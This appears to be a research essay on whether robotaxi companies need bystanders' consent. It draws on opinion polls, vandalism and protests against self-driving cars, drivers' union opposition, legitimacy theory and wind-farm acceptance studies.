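About 68% of American respondents wanted companies to anonymize camera and sensor data so that it does not identify other road users, which supports blurring everybody by default. Half rejected the idea that pedestrians and cyclists should carry radio tags to help autonomous vehicles detect them, and a third accepted it. The tags would serve the opposite purpose from an opt-out badge, but the answers suggest that many people would resent having to carry either.

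The wording of a poll question can make the same public look supportive of driverless vehicles or opposed to them. Majorities in the UK (52%) and the US (58%) said that the technology should be developed, but only 26% and 29% would be comfortable sharing the road with it. Around the same time, in November 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 26% of Americans thought widespread use of driverless passenger vehicles would be good for society, while 44% thought it would be bad and most of the rest were unsure.

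### Experts and everybody else

Tennant and colleagues also gave a shorter version of the survey to 80 people with a professional or personal interest in self-driving vehicles, whom they loosely call experts. The experts' answers differed greatly from those in the main survey.

| Statement or question | UK public | US public | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Comfortable using the roads alongside self-driving vehicles | 26% | 29% | 65% |
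| Comfortable riding in one | 24% | 28% | 68% |
| It must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself | 86% | 79% | 46% |
| Introduce them only with support from a clear majority | 66% | 60% | 12% (technical experts only) |
| Companies must always be able to explain their vehicles' actions | 91% | 89% | 75% |
| *Disagree* that the technology companies should regulate them | 30% | 25% | 77% |

The 12% covers only the experts who worked on the technology. There were at most 37 of them, so the 69% who rejected the need for majority support amount to about two dozen people. The expert report also gives higher figures for the public on this statement, 76% in the UK and 70% in the US, and does not explain the difference. The gap between the public and these experts is close to 50 points even with the lower figures.

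The results on labelling are inconsistent too. The summaries of both public surveys state that 61% of experts rejected the idea that it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself, which cannot be true if 46% agreed. HERE Technologies, a mapping company that supplies carmakers, reports that nearly half of the experts in the same survey were in favour and almost a third against, which fits the 46%. The experts were apparently divided on labelling, while the public overwhelmingly wanted it.

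The experts were far more opposed than the public to letting companies regulate themselves. At least 70% of them also thought that pedestrians should not have to adapt to the vehicles, compared with just over 40% of Americans. But the technical experts rejected making the introduction of the vehicles depend on popular support. Most experts wanted a regulator to give permission on the public's behalf, while most members of the public also wanted a majority of people to support it.

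It is also unclear whether the experts differed from the public because they knew more. Almost 90% of them were men, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts and two Reddit forums. Their general enthusiasm matched that of the most technologically optimistic tenth of men in the public samples, who were not experts. People who like new technology are more likely to make a career of it, so liking it may explain much of the gap.

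Tennant and colleagues doubt that better information will close that gap, though companies often expect it to. One reason is that comfort levels in their series of British surveys had barely changed since 2015, despite years of publicity. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* (Stares, 2024) analyses what the same respondents wrote about the vehicles in their own words, an average of 27 words each. They mentioned hopes about safety, but more often concerns. Stares argues that developers should treat such views as "social intelligence" that could improve transport, instead of as mistakes to correct.

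Later events only partly support this argument. In the UK survey, 60% of the public respondents, but only 31% of the experts, worried that the vehicles would drive less well because they lack human common sense. The public had a point, since cars that halt for no visible reason confuse other road users. But 41% of the public respondents also thought the vehicles would be dangerous for pedestrians, and Waymo's cars have since had 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Because nobody can judge crash rates from the sidewalk, ordinary road users seem to be better at foreseeing awkward encounters than at estimating how often the vehicles will crash.

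The public and the experts also disagreed about how safe autonomous vehicles need to be. About 61% of the UK sample and 62% of the US sample wanted the vehicles either to be much safer than the safest human driver or never to cause a serious collision. Experts tended to choose a lower standard. Waymo compares its vehicles with human drivers in general, so its 82% reduction in injury crashes does not show that it has met the standard most respondents chose.

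### Britain says no, for now

Britain is a useful case in 2026 because it is deciding whether to let robotaxi companies carry passengers, and few residents have had a chance to ride in one. In January, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults in Great Britain whether cars with no human driver on board should be allowed on British roads. Only 20% said yes, 62% said no, and 18% did not know.

In the same poll, YouGov asked how willing people would be to ride in such a car if the law allowed it. About 23% were willing and 68% were not. Almost as many people would keep the cars off the road as would refuse to ride in one. For many Britons this is evidently more than personal taste, because someone who merely dislikes driverless cars could still let others use them.

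Other polls mix up people's willingness to ride in driverless vehicles with their willingness to allow them on the road. In a poll of 1,000 British adults, YouGov found that 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis, and that 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver at the same price and convenience. The second figure should worry companies that hope to sell rides, but regulators can't use it to decide whether to permit driverless taxis, because people who prefer a human driver may not object to others riding without one.

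Londoners are less hostile. The London Assembly's *YouGov survey finds opposition to the introduction of autonomous passenger vehicles* reports a June poll of 1,053 Londoners, in which 42% opposed such vehicles in the city, 29% were in favour and 29% took neither side. Opponents were not a majority, but a rule requiring clear majority support would still have kept robotaxis out.

Only 17% of Londoners trusted the companies a great deal or a fair amount to collect and analyse personal data. Even if all of these people supported the vehicles, about two in five supporters would not have that trust, so accepting the cars does not always mean accepting their data collection. The most common worries about using the vehicles were how they would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48%), road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%).

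A better safety record would probably not satisfy everyone. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe that they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Some people also care which companies operate them, and that concern would remain even if the cars never crashed. In an April poll by Opinium, 41% of respondents agreed that only companies from the UK or allied countries should operate driverless vehicles on British roads.

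YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. British figures are therefore a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

Suppose 62% of households objected to robotaxis and collective consent worked by majority vote on each block. With 40 households per block, as in the earlier example, more than nine in ten blocks would shut robotaxis out.

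A poll differs from a vote, though, because the people who answered had heard no debate, had no particular proposal in front of them and did not have to live with the result. A national sample also includes many people who live far from any planned service. Someone in rural Wales counts as much in the January poll as a resident of Elder Street, where Waymo's test cars kept waking people up. Polling only people in the area would solve that problem, but someone would have to decide how large the area should be.

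### Does meeting the cars change people's minds?

Robotaxi companies answer that people come to accept the cars once they try them. The American survey seems to support them. Batur and Pendyala found that experience predicted comfort better than anything else they measured. About 72% of people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who had not.

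But only 7% of American adults had ridden in one, and they were an unusual group. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have done so as those aged 65 and over, and men were more than twice as likely as women. The rate was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college or an associate degree.

The same sorts of people also report more comfort in general. Those with graduate degrees were about three times as likely to be comfortable as those with a high school education or less. More importantly, people who find the cars frightening are unlikely to hail one, so riders were probably more comfortable than everyone else before their first trip. The ride may have reassured them further, but a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two effects.

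Riders of autonomous vehicles were roughly three times as likely as others to be comfortable walking or biking near one. Given the overall figure of 22%, this means about 58% of riders and 19% of everyone else were comfortable. Even if riding caused the whole difference and would affect everyone the same way, giving every adult in the country a ride would still leave about four in ten not comfortable near the cars on foot or by bike.

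Americans have not obviously become more comfortable with self-driving vehicles as robotaxis have spread. In early 2022, 29% of Americans in the *Driverless Futures?* survey were comfortable sharing the road with self-driving vehicles. In early 2026, about 25% of those in the Transportation Heartbeat survey were comfortable driving alongside one. The two surveys used different samples and wording, so the difference is not evidence that comfort fell. But if seeing the cars quickly made people more comfortable, and enough Americans had seen them, some increase might have appeared by now.

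Phoenix offers a more local test, because driverless cars had operated there for years by 2022. Tennant and colleagues surveyed 152 people in Maricopa County, which includes the city. The respondents were slightly more favourable towards driverless cars than other Americans, but marginally less favourable than 206 people from the southwestern states in the main sample. Their difference from other Americans may therefore have more to do with the region than with exposure to the cars, though the groups are too small to settle the matter. Just over half of the Maricopa respondents had never seen the vehicles or did not know they were there, and only three had used them.

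A stronger design surveys people before and after they meet the vehicles, as the UK government's *Great Self-Driving Exploration* did in three places. It collected 450 responses before rides and 352 afterwards, polled 250 residents near each site who had not ridden, and surveyed 4,027 people elsewhere for comparison. The residents are the most useful group for judging the effect on bystanders because, unlike the riders, they did not volunteer. Not all riders answered both surveys. If those who disliked the ride were less likely to answer the second one, opinion would seem to improve even if nobody had changed their mind.

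Unlike riders, pedestrians and cyclists who encounter autonomous cars have not chosen them. In 2017, Bike Pittsburgh, a local cycling and walking group, surveyed people in Pittsburgh, an early test city. *Perceptions and Expectations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Penmetsa et al., 2019) reports that respondents who had encountered the cars while walking or cycling expected greater safety benefits from them than those who had not. This is better evidence about bystanders than a survey of riders, although enthusiasts may be more likely to notice and remember a test car. The cars also had safety drivers at the time, so encountering one was not quite the same as encountering an empty car.

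Penmetsa and colleagues concluded that policymakers should give the public more chances to interact with autonomous vehicles, including by letting companies test them on public roads. That may be good advice for making the cars more popular, but it gets the order of consent wrong, because it exposes people first and expects them to approve later. If they do approve, the city has a good reason to let the cars stay, but people who still object after a year will already have been exposed for that year.

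## What has happened where people felt they were not asked?

Over the past decade, people have thrown rocks at autonomous cars, blocked them, disabled them with traffic cones and burned them. Some were angry that nobody had asked them before the cars arrived. Others worried about their jobs, the cars' cameras or their children's safety, and many gave no reason.

### Rocks and slashed tyres in Arizona

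Around 2017, Waymo began testing self-driving vans in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, usually with an employee on board to take over if necessary. *People are slashing tyres and throwing rocks at self-driving cars in Arizona* (Cuthbertson, 2018) reported that by December 2018 police had recorded 21 incidents involving the vans in two years. People threw rocks at least four times, and a man slashed the tyre of a van stopped at an intersection. Another man pointed a revolver at a van and its driver. He told police that he "despises" driverless cars and mentioned the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in neighbouring Tempe, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

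The same newspaper interviewed a couple who had forced vans to stop, once by driving a Jeep head-on towards one. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," the woman said. But the couple said the trouble began when a van nearly hit their 10-year-old son as he played in a cul-de-sac. It is hard to tell whether they would have minded not being asked if the vans had never frightened them.

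In KGOU's *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019), Ryan Randazzo, who covered the attacks for The Arizona Republic, said that driving mistakes had triggered almost none of them. He described residents' general unease about a company testing this technology in their community. Some disliked the cameras, or the vans that parked for long periods outside their homes, and others feared for drivers' jobs. Herzberg's death cannot explain all the attacks, because some happened before it.

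In August 2018, a drunk man stood in front of a Waymo van and told police he was sick of the company driving in his neighbourhood. The employee inside declined to press charges and said Waymo preferred to stop sending vehicles to the area. If it did stop, the man's objection kept the vehicles out of the area, although no law gave him the right to opt out.

Waymo said at the time that it had found Arizonans welcoming and that it worked with the communities where it drove, including police and emergency crews. Good relations with the police are useful but do not replace asking residents.

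### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In July 2023 an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel, which campaigns for cycling, walking and public transport, publicised a way to stop a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its hood. California's utilities commission was about to vote on letting Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. "Hell no, we do not consent to this," the group said in a video quoted in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023). The group stopped about ten cars on its most successful night that week, according to Mission Local (2023).

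This campaign is the incident most clearly connected to consent. The protesters used the word "consent", timed their action to a decision and tried to influence the state commission that would make it. One of them complained to Mission Local that the decision was not up to San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors. The city's fire department was also unhappy, and its chief said it had logged 66 incidents since May 2022, in which cars had run over hoses, blocked fire engines and driven into active fire scenes.

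The group also had objections that a vote would not have resolved. It said the cars filmed people and delayed buses, and it opposes the dominance of cars in general, with or without human drivers.

When the commission postponed its vote until August, the activists called the delay "a sign that our campaign is working", according to the technology newsletter Disconnect. The commission then approved the expansion three to one, and the activists kept placing cones. Cruise left the city's streets that October because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, not because of the cones.

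San Francisco had seen similar protests before. Activists had blocked the private buses that took Google's employees to work, and people had thrown rental scooters into the bay, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023). Manissa Maharawal, who studies these protests, told KQED that companies repeatedly try out products in the city "with very little input from anyone who lives here".

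### What people wrote to the regulator

Other San Franciscans objected in writing. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 comments (2,283 sentences) sent to the commission between February 2020 and August 2023. Most of the commenters seemed to have encountered the cars as other road users, and only a few reported riding in one. The comments therefore give bystanders' reasons in their own words, which most surveys lack.

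Nordhoff first identified the most common words, then read the comments and grouped the complaints into themes. Each theme had a list of keywords, and a computer program counted the sentences that contained at least two of them.

| Theme | Sentences counted |
|---|---:|
| Conflict situations, such as near misses | 76 |
| Lack of eye contact or other communication | 76 |
| Congestion and blocked traffic | 52 |
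| Access for disabled passengers | 51 |
| Data privacy | 42 |
| Unpredictable driving | 26 |
| Public engagement | 25 |
| Energy use and pollution | 21 |
| Unemployment | 19 |
| Effects on public transport, walking and cycling | 17 |
| Liability | 16 |
| Safety benefits | 1 |
| Illegal driving; transparency; threat to humanity | 0 each |

The "public engagement" theme includes consent, with keywords such as "without consent" and "guinea pigs". One commenter wrote that San Franciscans had become the companies' "lab rats". Another complained that residents put at risk would get no compensation while the companies kept the profits. This complaint resembles Nozick's worry about who keeps the gains when someone crosses another person's boundaries.

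By a very rough count, near misses came up three times as often as public engagement. The counts for all themes add up to 422, and one sentence can count towards several themes, so at least four fifths of the sentences matched none.

The two-keyword rule also misses obvious cases. One person's sentence, "We did not consent to this", would not count because it contains none of the listed keywords. The person's next sentence, about being "experimented on by corporations", contains two and presumably would. A sentence whose only keywords were "oppose" and "billionaires" would also count towards public engagement, even if it had nothing to do with being asked. Nordhoff quotes eight comments praising the cars' safety, but the count for that theme is one. The count for illegal driving is zero, although one commenter described a Cruise car running a stop sign. Nordhoff acknowledges that the rule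 explains some of the low counts.

The commenters were also self-selected. Later commenters could read and repeat earlier comments, and Safe Street Rebel was urging residents to put pressure on the commission. The comments are therefore good evidence of the reasons opponents gave, but a poor measure of how many San Franciscans shared them.

Consent also came up under other themes. One person objected that people who refuse to be filmed cannot avoid the cameras, a complaint about both consent and privacy. Several cyclists and pedestrians wrote that they relied on eye contact with drivers. A blind commenter feared that a car might hit their guide dog at a crossing. Asking these people first would have helped them only if their answers had changed how the cars behaved.

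### Two fires

On the evening of 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations, a crowd surrounded a Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown. Somebody broke a window and threw in a firework, and the car burned. It had no passengers, and nobody reported an injury. Fortune (2024) said it was unclear whether the celebrations had got out of control or the crowd was hostile to robotaxis. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024) reported that investigators had identified a 14-year-old boy as a suspect, and KTVU's *Waymo vandalism in San Francisco Chinatown pinned on teen, charges forthcoming* reported that prosecutors had filed charges. These reports do not show that the crowd was protesting.

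In Los Angeles on 8 June 2025, people burned at least five Waymo cars during protests against immigration raids. To explain the attacks, TIME (2025) cited a report that some people wanted to obstruct traffic, along with social media posts that called the cars part of a police surveillance state. Two months earlier, 404 Media (2025) had reported on the city police's use of Waymo footage. According to heise online's *Vandalism*, Waymo assumed that its cars had been there by chance and had not been singled out.

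Protesters also damaged Lime rental scooters, and Fortune (2025) suggested that both the scooters and the cars may simply have been in the wrong place. People painted slogans on the cars against the immigration agency, not Waymo. A parked car with no driver is easy to use as a barricade, and people can burn it without confronting anyone face to face. Surveillance probably mattered to some of the crowd, but there is little evidence that it was the main reason people attacked the cars.

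The motive is clearer among activists in San Francisco, where people vandalised Waymo cars the same weekend. A member of Safe Street Rebel called the cars "drones on the ground" in Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared*, while explaining why other people might have attacked them.

### Trapped passengers and a gridlocked holiday

By 2026 robotaxis were carrying far more people, and some were attacked with passengers inside. In January, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The car would not move while the man stood beside it. The attack lasted about six minutes and ended after cheering bystanders distracted him, as The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) recounts. Waymo called the incident a "rare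 occurrence".

Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo in the city's Marina District on 9 May when two men stopped it. One grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while they climbed on it and smashed its windows. Watson asked the company's remote staff to move the car, but they declined, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). He said he had feared for his life, and he later sought therapy. The attackers' motive is unknown.

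As crowds left San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks show, Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and brought key streets to a standstill, according to a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie to California's transportation secretary. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, also reports that Uber, which competes with Waymo in the city, blamed it for much of the gridlock. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including the Super Bowl and World Cup matches.

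Lurie wanted Waymo to share more information with local agencies and to prove that it could keep traffic moving before it deployed cars at such events. He did not ask for a ban. His complaint was about authority as well as performance, since he had to take his request to the state even though he was mayor of the affected city.

### Drivers who would lose their work

The best-organised opposition has come from people who drive for a living. In Atlanta, ride-hailing drivers rallied in July 2026 and circulated a petition for regulation (95.5 WSB, *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta*, 2026). Their union then proposed a fee of $0.50 to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for retraining. The union said drivers were earning less and waiting longer for fares, but it had collected no hard data (Landymore, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, 2026).

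If Atlanta had charged such a fee on a million rides, it would have raised between $500,000 and $1 million. The Star cited a retraining cost of $24,000 per worker in California. At that rate, the money would retrain about 20 to 40 people, so the proposal seems modest compared with the number of jobs at stake.

Massachusetts drivers have had more success. In the spring of 2026, opposition from the state's App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 people, led the governor's office to drop a provision that would have legalised driverless ride-hailing (Wilkins, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, 2026). In October, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in Cambridge, where several groups warned the city's transportation committee of economic and safety risks (Petersen, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*, 2026).

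These drivers are bystanders too, but they object mainly because the cars compete with them for work. A referendum in favour of the cars would not replace their wages. Unlike a pedestrian at a crossing, they also have an organisation that can bargain for them and whose members vote.

The same conflict arose under a very different political system in Wuhan, China, where a taxi company asked the city's authorities in 2024 to limit Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, because its taxi drivers were losing income. Some residents mocked the cars for holding up traffic, calling them "stupid radishes", a play on the service's Chinese name. Wuhan's government had supported the service. The lack of large street protests there is weak evidence that people agreed to it, because protesting is much riskier in China than in San Francisco.

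### Damage to sidewalk robots

People also kick, tip over and steal from delivery robots, which are lighter and easier to attack than cars. Starship Technologies' delivery robots screech when somebody picks them up. Attacks on robots are even harder to interpret than attacks on cars, since a thief may want only the food. Researchers have watched children block, insult and kick robots in public even when the robots asked them to stop, which looks more like play or bullying than a dispute about consent.

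Resistance was clearer in San Francisco, where an animal charity used a security robot in 2017 to patrol the sidewalks around its building. Homeless people nearby said the robot was harassing them. Somebody covered it with a tarpaulin, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors, and the charity took it off the streets. The homeless people had a stronger complaint than most pedestrians have against a delivery robot, because this robot was there to watch them and they had nowhere else to go.

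### Does missing consent cause the backlash?

If a lack of consent causes the backlash, asking people first should reduce it. How much depends on what they are angry about.

| Motive | Example | What asking first might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Safe Street Rebel's cones | A good deal, if residents could have refused |
| Safety | The couple in Chandler | Little, unless the vans drove differently or elsewhere |
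| Jobs | Drivers' unions in Atlanta and Massachusetts | Little, without compensation or limits on the service |
| Surveillance | San Francisco activists in 2025 | Little, without limits on footage |
| Hostility to technology companies | Blockades of Google's buses | Unclear, since the anger predates the cars |
| No stated aim | The Chinatown fire | Probably nothing |

A lack of consent may still make the other grievances worse. A parent whose child has a near miss will probably be angrier if the company never said it was testing on the street. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist who thought the Arizona attackers were "lashing out justifiably", argued that people increasingly doubt that the companies have their interests at heart. People might be less distrustful if they were asked and saw that their answers made a difference. The incidents are consistent with this idea but do not test it.

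They are also consistent with simpler explanations. No robotaxi company has obtained individual consent from bystanders anywhere, so the lack of consent cannot explain why San Francisco has had more trouble than San Diego. San Francisco has had driverless cars for longer, its streets are crowded, and its activists already had experience confronting technology companies. Driverless cars there had also blocked fire engines and buses before the cones appeared. In Los Angeles, the fires broke out during a protest about something else.

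Collective consent varies from place to place, but no American city appears to have held a binding vote of its residents before robotaxis arrived, so there is no clear example of a city that held one and then avoided conflict. San Francisco's experience suggests that consultation alone does not prevent it. The state commission accepted written comments for more than three years, and protesters began disabling robotaxis with traffic cones during that period. Asking for people's views and then approving the cars over their objections may even have added to the anger, although nobody can know how the city would have reacted without any consultation.

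Minneapolis may provide better evidence later. Its council held a public hearing in September 2026 on requiring paid, licensed drivers to monitor autonomous vehicles (MPR News, *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations*, 2026). It scheduled a final vote for 1 October on a measure that the mayor had criticised and could veto (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). But comparing cities that hold hearings with cities that don't could mislead. Councils are more likely to hold hearings where people already object, so consultation might seem to cause the trouble that prompted it.

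Nordhoff cites research on wind farms that found little local resistance where people shared fairly in the costs and benefits, could take part in the decision, and trusted the outsiders behind the project. If robotaxis are similar, asking residents would deal with only part of the problem. Atlanta's drivers, for instance, want a share of the money.

### Are the attacks becoming more common?

Attacks on self-driving cars get more coverage than they did in 2018, but there are also far more of these cars. A fair comparison would count attacks per mile driven, but nobody appears to publish the figures needed.

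Waymo said in 2018 that its vans drove more than 25,000 miles a day in Arizona. At that rate, they would have covered about 18 million miles in two years, and the 21 attacks in Chandler would amount to roughly 1.2 per million miles. The true rate in Chandler was probably higher, since the fleet had been smaller earlier on and also drove in other towns. Many attacks may also have gone unreported.

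At a rate of 1.2 attacks per million miles, Waymo's California fleet would have been attacked about 38 times between July and September 2026, or three times a week. News reports describe far fewer attacks, but they would miss most slashed tyres and thrown rocks. Attacks could have become rarer per mile but more frequent overall, and to someone living in San Francisco they would seem more frequent.

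A few people can also distort any count of incidents. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) charged one man with vandalising Waymo cars 17 times in three days, nearly as many incidents as Chandler's police recorded in two years. He pleaded not guilty. Counting each incident separately would make it look as if hostility had suddenly spread, when one person might be responsible for all 17.

Attacks that trap passengers, like those Fulop and Watson experienced, seem very rare. Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week, so even one such attack a month would affect about one ride in two million.

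### When obstruction wrongs other people

John Rawls defined civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a public, nonviolent and conscientious act against the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. He also thought protesters should be willing to accept the legal consequences. Safe Street Rebel's campaign fits part of this definition, since the group explained its purpose, tried to influence a pending decision and did no lasting damage to the cars. But its members wore masks and stayed anonymous, partly because they were unsure whether the tactic was legal.

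To limit the harm to others, they also made it a rule to choose empty cars and avoid bus stops and intersections. Tinted windows made it hard to see inside, and one night they tried to put a cone on a Waymo with a woman in it, who swore at them. They then agreed to call out "clear" only once they were sure that a car was empty.

Disabling a robotaxi with a traffic cone can hurt people who have no part in the dispute. San Francisco's transport agency shared many of the activists' concerns about robotaxis, but it refused to endorse any action that left more of the cars stuck in the street, where they could delay buses and emergency crews. Protesters who object to being put at risk without their consent may do the same to someone whose ambulance is stuck behind a coned car.

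Setting the cars on fire is much harder to defend because it endangers people nearby. When the batteries burned in Los Angeles, temperatures passed 1,000 degrees Celsius and the cars gave off hydrogen fluoride, a gas that damages the lungs, according to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025). Anyone nearby could have breathed it in, including other protesters. The attacks in Chandler also endangered people, because most of the vans had an employee inside who had to take the wheel suddenly when someone drove at them.

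When protesters block a robotaxi, they can trap passengers who agreed only to a ride. Some people who block the cars aren't protesting. Two men stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo in San Francisco in 2024 because they wanted her phone number, KQED reported. In Los Angeles, five men on electric bikes surrounded a Waymo for about five minutes and demanded that its passenger open the car.

They could do this because the cars stop for anyone standing nearby, which also protects pedestrians. Fulop wants Waymo to intervene when somebody threatens its riders. But if remote staff could drive a car out of danger, they might misjudge the situation and hit a pedestrian who had only stopped in front of it. A safer change would be to send help faster, or to let staff reverse the car when the cameras show the road behind is clear.

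After the attack on his car, Watson asked Waymo for the camera recording, but the company refused, saying he had given no proper legal justification. According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for the recording unless Waymo wanted to press charges over its damaged car.

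## Does a technology need public legitimacy in order to spread?

Robotaxis have kept spreading even though people have disabled them with traffic cones, set them on fire and held union rallies against them. This growth is some evidence against the practical argument that companies should ask the public first because they will fail if people think their cars have no right to be on the streets. That argument depends on *legitimacy*, the general belief that an activity is proper within a society's norms. A robotaxi service can be legal and popular with its riders but still lack legitimacy.

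### Adopters and everyone else

The standard account of how new products spread comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) drew on studies of farmers deciding whether to plant hybrid maize. A few people try an innovation, others watch what happens to them, and most of the rest follow, so the number of users traces an S-shaped curve over time. Rogers called the first 2.5% of users innovators and the next 13.5% early adopters. Seven percent of American adults have ridden in an autonomous vehicle, which would put the country in the early-adopter stage.

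In Rogers's account, people adopt an innovation faster if it is clearly better than what they already use, suits their habits and is easy to understand. They also adopt it faster if they can try it without committing to it and see it working for others. A robotaxi meets most of these conditions for a passenger, who can take one ride and never take another. A pedestrian cannot try having the cars on her street and then have them removed. The first robotaxi on a street exposes everyone there to the technology, including people who have never ridden in one, so we can learn very little about bystanders from an adoption curve.

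Rogers recognised that groups and authorities also make decisions about innovations. He criticised his own field for assuming that innovations ought to spread and for blaming individuals who resisted them. Nordhoff similarly argues that research on autonomous vehicles should give resistance as much attention as acceptance, because resistance can come from legitimate concerns.

Much recent research still concentrates on adoption. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), which covers 17 countries, cites Rogers alongside the technology acceptance model. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) examines why travellers adopt robotaxis that are already in service. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, again links acceptance to previous exposure, but also mentions pedestrians who wanted autonomous vehicles to become part of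 public transport. Counting riders would not capture such views about what the technology should be for.

### Self-interest, moral approval and habit

Research on legitimacy is more useful for understanding bystanders because people can judge an organisation without being its customers. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms. *Pragmatic* legitimacy rests on self-interest, *moral* legitimacy on a judgement that the activity is right, and *cognitive* legitimacy on the activity making sense to people or being taken for granted.

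Waymo has a good deal of pragmatic legitimacy among its riders, who get a service they want. It has much less among ride-hailing drivers, who may lose their income. A pedestrian could also approve out of self-interest if she believed the cars made her safer, though she would have to know the crash figures and trust them.

Moral approval can go against self-interest. A rider may enjoy the service and still think the company should have asked the city first. An Atlanta driver could accept that the cars save lives but oppose them because the company offers nothing to the people it displaces.

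Cognitive legitimacy is the hardest kind to see because its sign is mostly that people no longer discuss something. Hardly anyone asks whether buses should be allowed on the road. Robotaxis are not yet taken for granted in most places, and a car that stops for no visible reason is also hard to understand. If robotaxis do become taken for granted, the companies will have their most secure kind of legitimacy, but it will also be the weakest evidence of consent, because people who take something for granted may never have considered whether they agree to it.

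### What wind farms add

There are few rigorous studies of whether asking people first makes them more accepting of robotaxis, but there are many for wind farms. Like robotaxis, wind farms impose on neighbours who are not customers, and governments have been building them near unwilling people for decades.

Wüstenhagen, Wolsink and Bürer (2007), in *Social acceptance of renewable energy innovation*, tried to explain why the public supports wind power in general while particular projects run into trouble. They distinguished three kinds of acceptance. *Socio-political* acceptance is support across society for the technology and related policies, *community* acceptance is support from the people and authorities near a site, and *market* acceptance is the willingness of customers to buy the technology and investors to fund it.

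A robotaxi company can have one kind of acceptance without the others. Waymo has market acceptance. When it began using its Santa Monica charging lots, it had a California permit but not the neighbours' acceptance. Robotaxis also seem to reverse the usual pattern for wind power. Polls find broad unease about them, yet the services thrive in particular cities because a company can fill its cars with an enthusiastic minority of residents.

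Nordhoff cites this research on fair process, fair distribution and trust. The San Francisco comments cannot show whether those conditions matter for robotaxis, because nobody varied how the city was consulted.

### Does a fair process make people more accepting?

In *A Turbine is not only a Turbine*, Liebe, Bartczak and Meyerhoff (2016) used an online survey to ask 889 people in Germany and 912 in Poland to imagine a new wind farm within 10 kilometres of home. Each person rated four descriptions of the wind farm on a scale from 1 (fully unacceptable) to 11 (fully acceptable). The descriptions varied whether citizens had a say at every step of planning, the number of turbines, the owner, where the electricity went, what happened to the tax revenue, and how many turbines other regions had.

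Because chance decided which descriptions people saw, the experiment can isolate the effect of each feature.

| Change in the description | Germany | Poland |
|---|---:|---:|
| Citizens have a say, instead of none | +0.51 | +0.39 |
| Electricity stays in the region, instead of going elsewhere | +0.47 | +0.15 |
| Local citizens own the farm, instead of an outside investor | +0.36 | +0.13 |
| 25 turbines instead of 6 | −0.19 | −0.29 |

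Having a say in planning raised acceptance more than anything else the researchers varied, including the size of the wind farm, but the effect was modest. The half-point increase was roughly a sixth of a standard deviation in the German answers, and average acceptance was already 6.6 in Germany and 7.8 in Poland. Most of the variation was between people. Some accepted nearly every wind farm they read about, while others accepted almost none. A fair process would probably win over people near the middle but not firm opponents.

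The respondents also read about a hypothetical process and never attended a meeting or lost a vote, so the result shows only that the promise of a say makes a project more acceptable. A real process could do better or worse, depending on whether anyone listened to the participants.

*Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects* (Firestone, Hoen and colleagues, 2018) uses a 2016 survey that collected 1,705 responses from Americans living within eight kilometres of a large turbine, across more than 600 projects. It focuses on residents who had moved in before construction and known about the plans. Only 13.3% of them felt that they personally had a say in the planning, although 34.5% thought that their community had one. About 41% considered the process moderately or very fair.

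People were more likely to call the process fair if they thought they had a say, if the community could influence the outcome, or if the developer was open with them. Openness accounted for about 20% of the variation in perceived fairness, compared with 3% for community influence and about 1% each for a personal say and a community say. Residents who thought the developer had been open also liked the finished wind farm more, even after the researchers allowed for its looks and noise.

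This is weaker evidence of causation than the experiment. The average project was about six years old, and people who had come to like their turbines may have remembered the developer more kindly. The survey also left out every project that opposition had stopped. But it is consistent with Miguel et al. (2026), a study of 300 residents of central Portugal, which found that trust, perceived fairness and meaningful engagement mattered far more than procedural formality or technical knowledge. A robotaxi company that holds the required hearing but keeps its incident data secret will probably not earn much goodwill.

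Wind developers can identify the people who live near a turbine, but a robotaxi passes people from all over a city. However, a company can change its robotaxi routes in an afternoon, while a turbine stays in place once built, so residents' views could still make a difference after the cars arrive.

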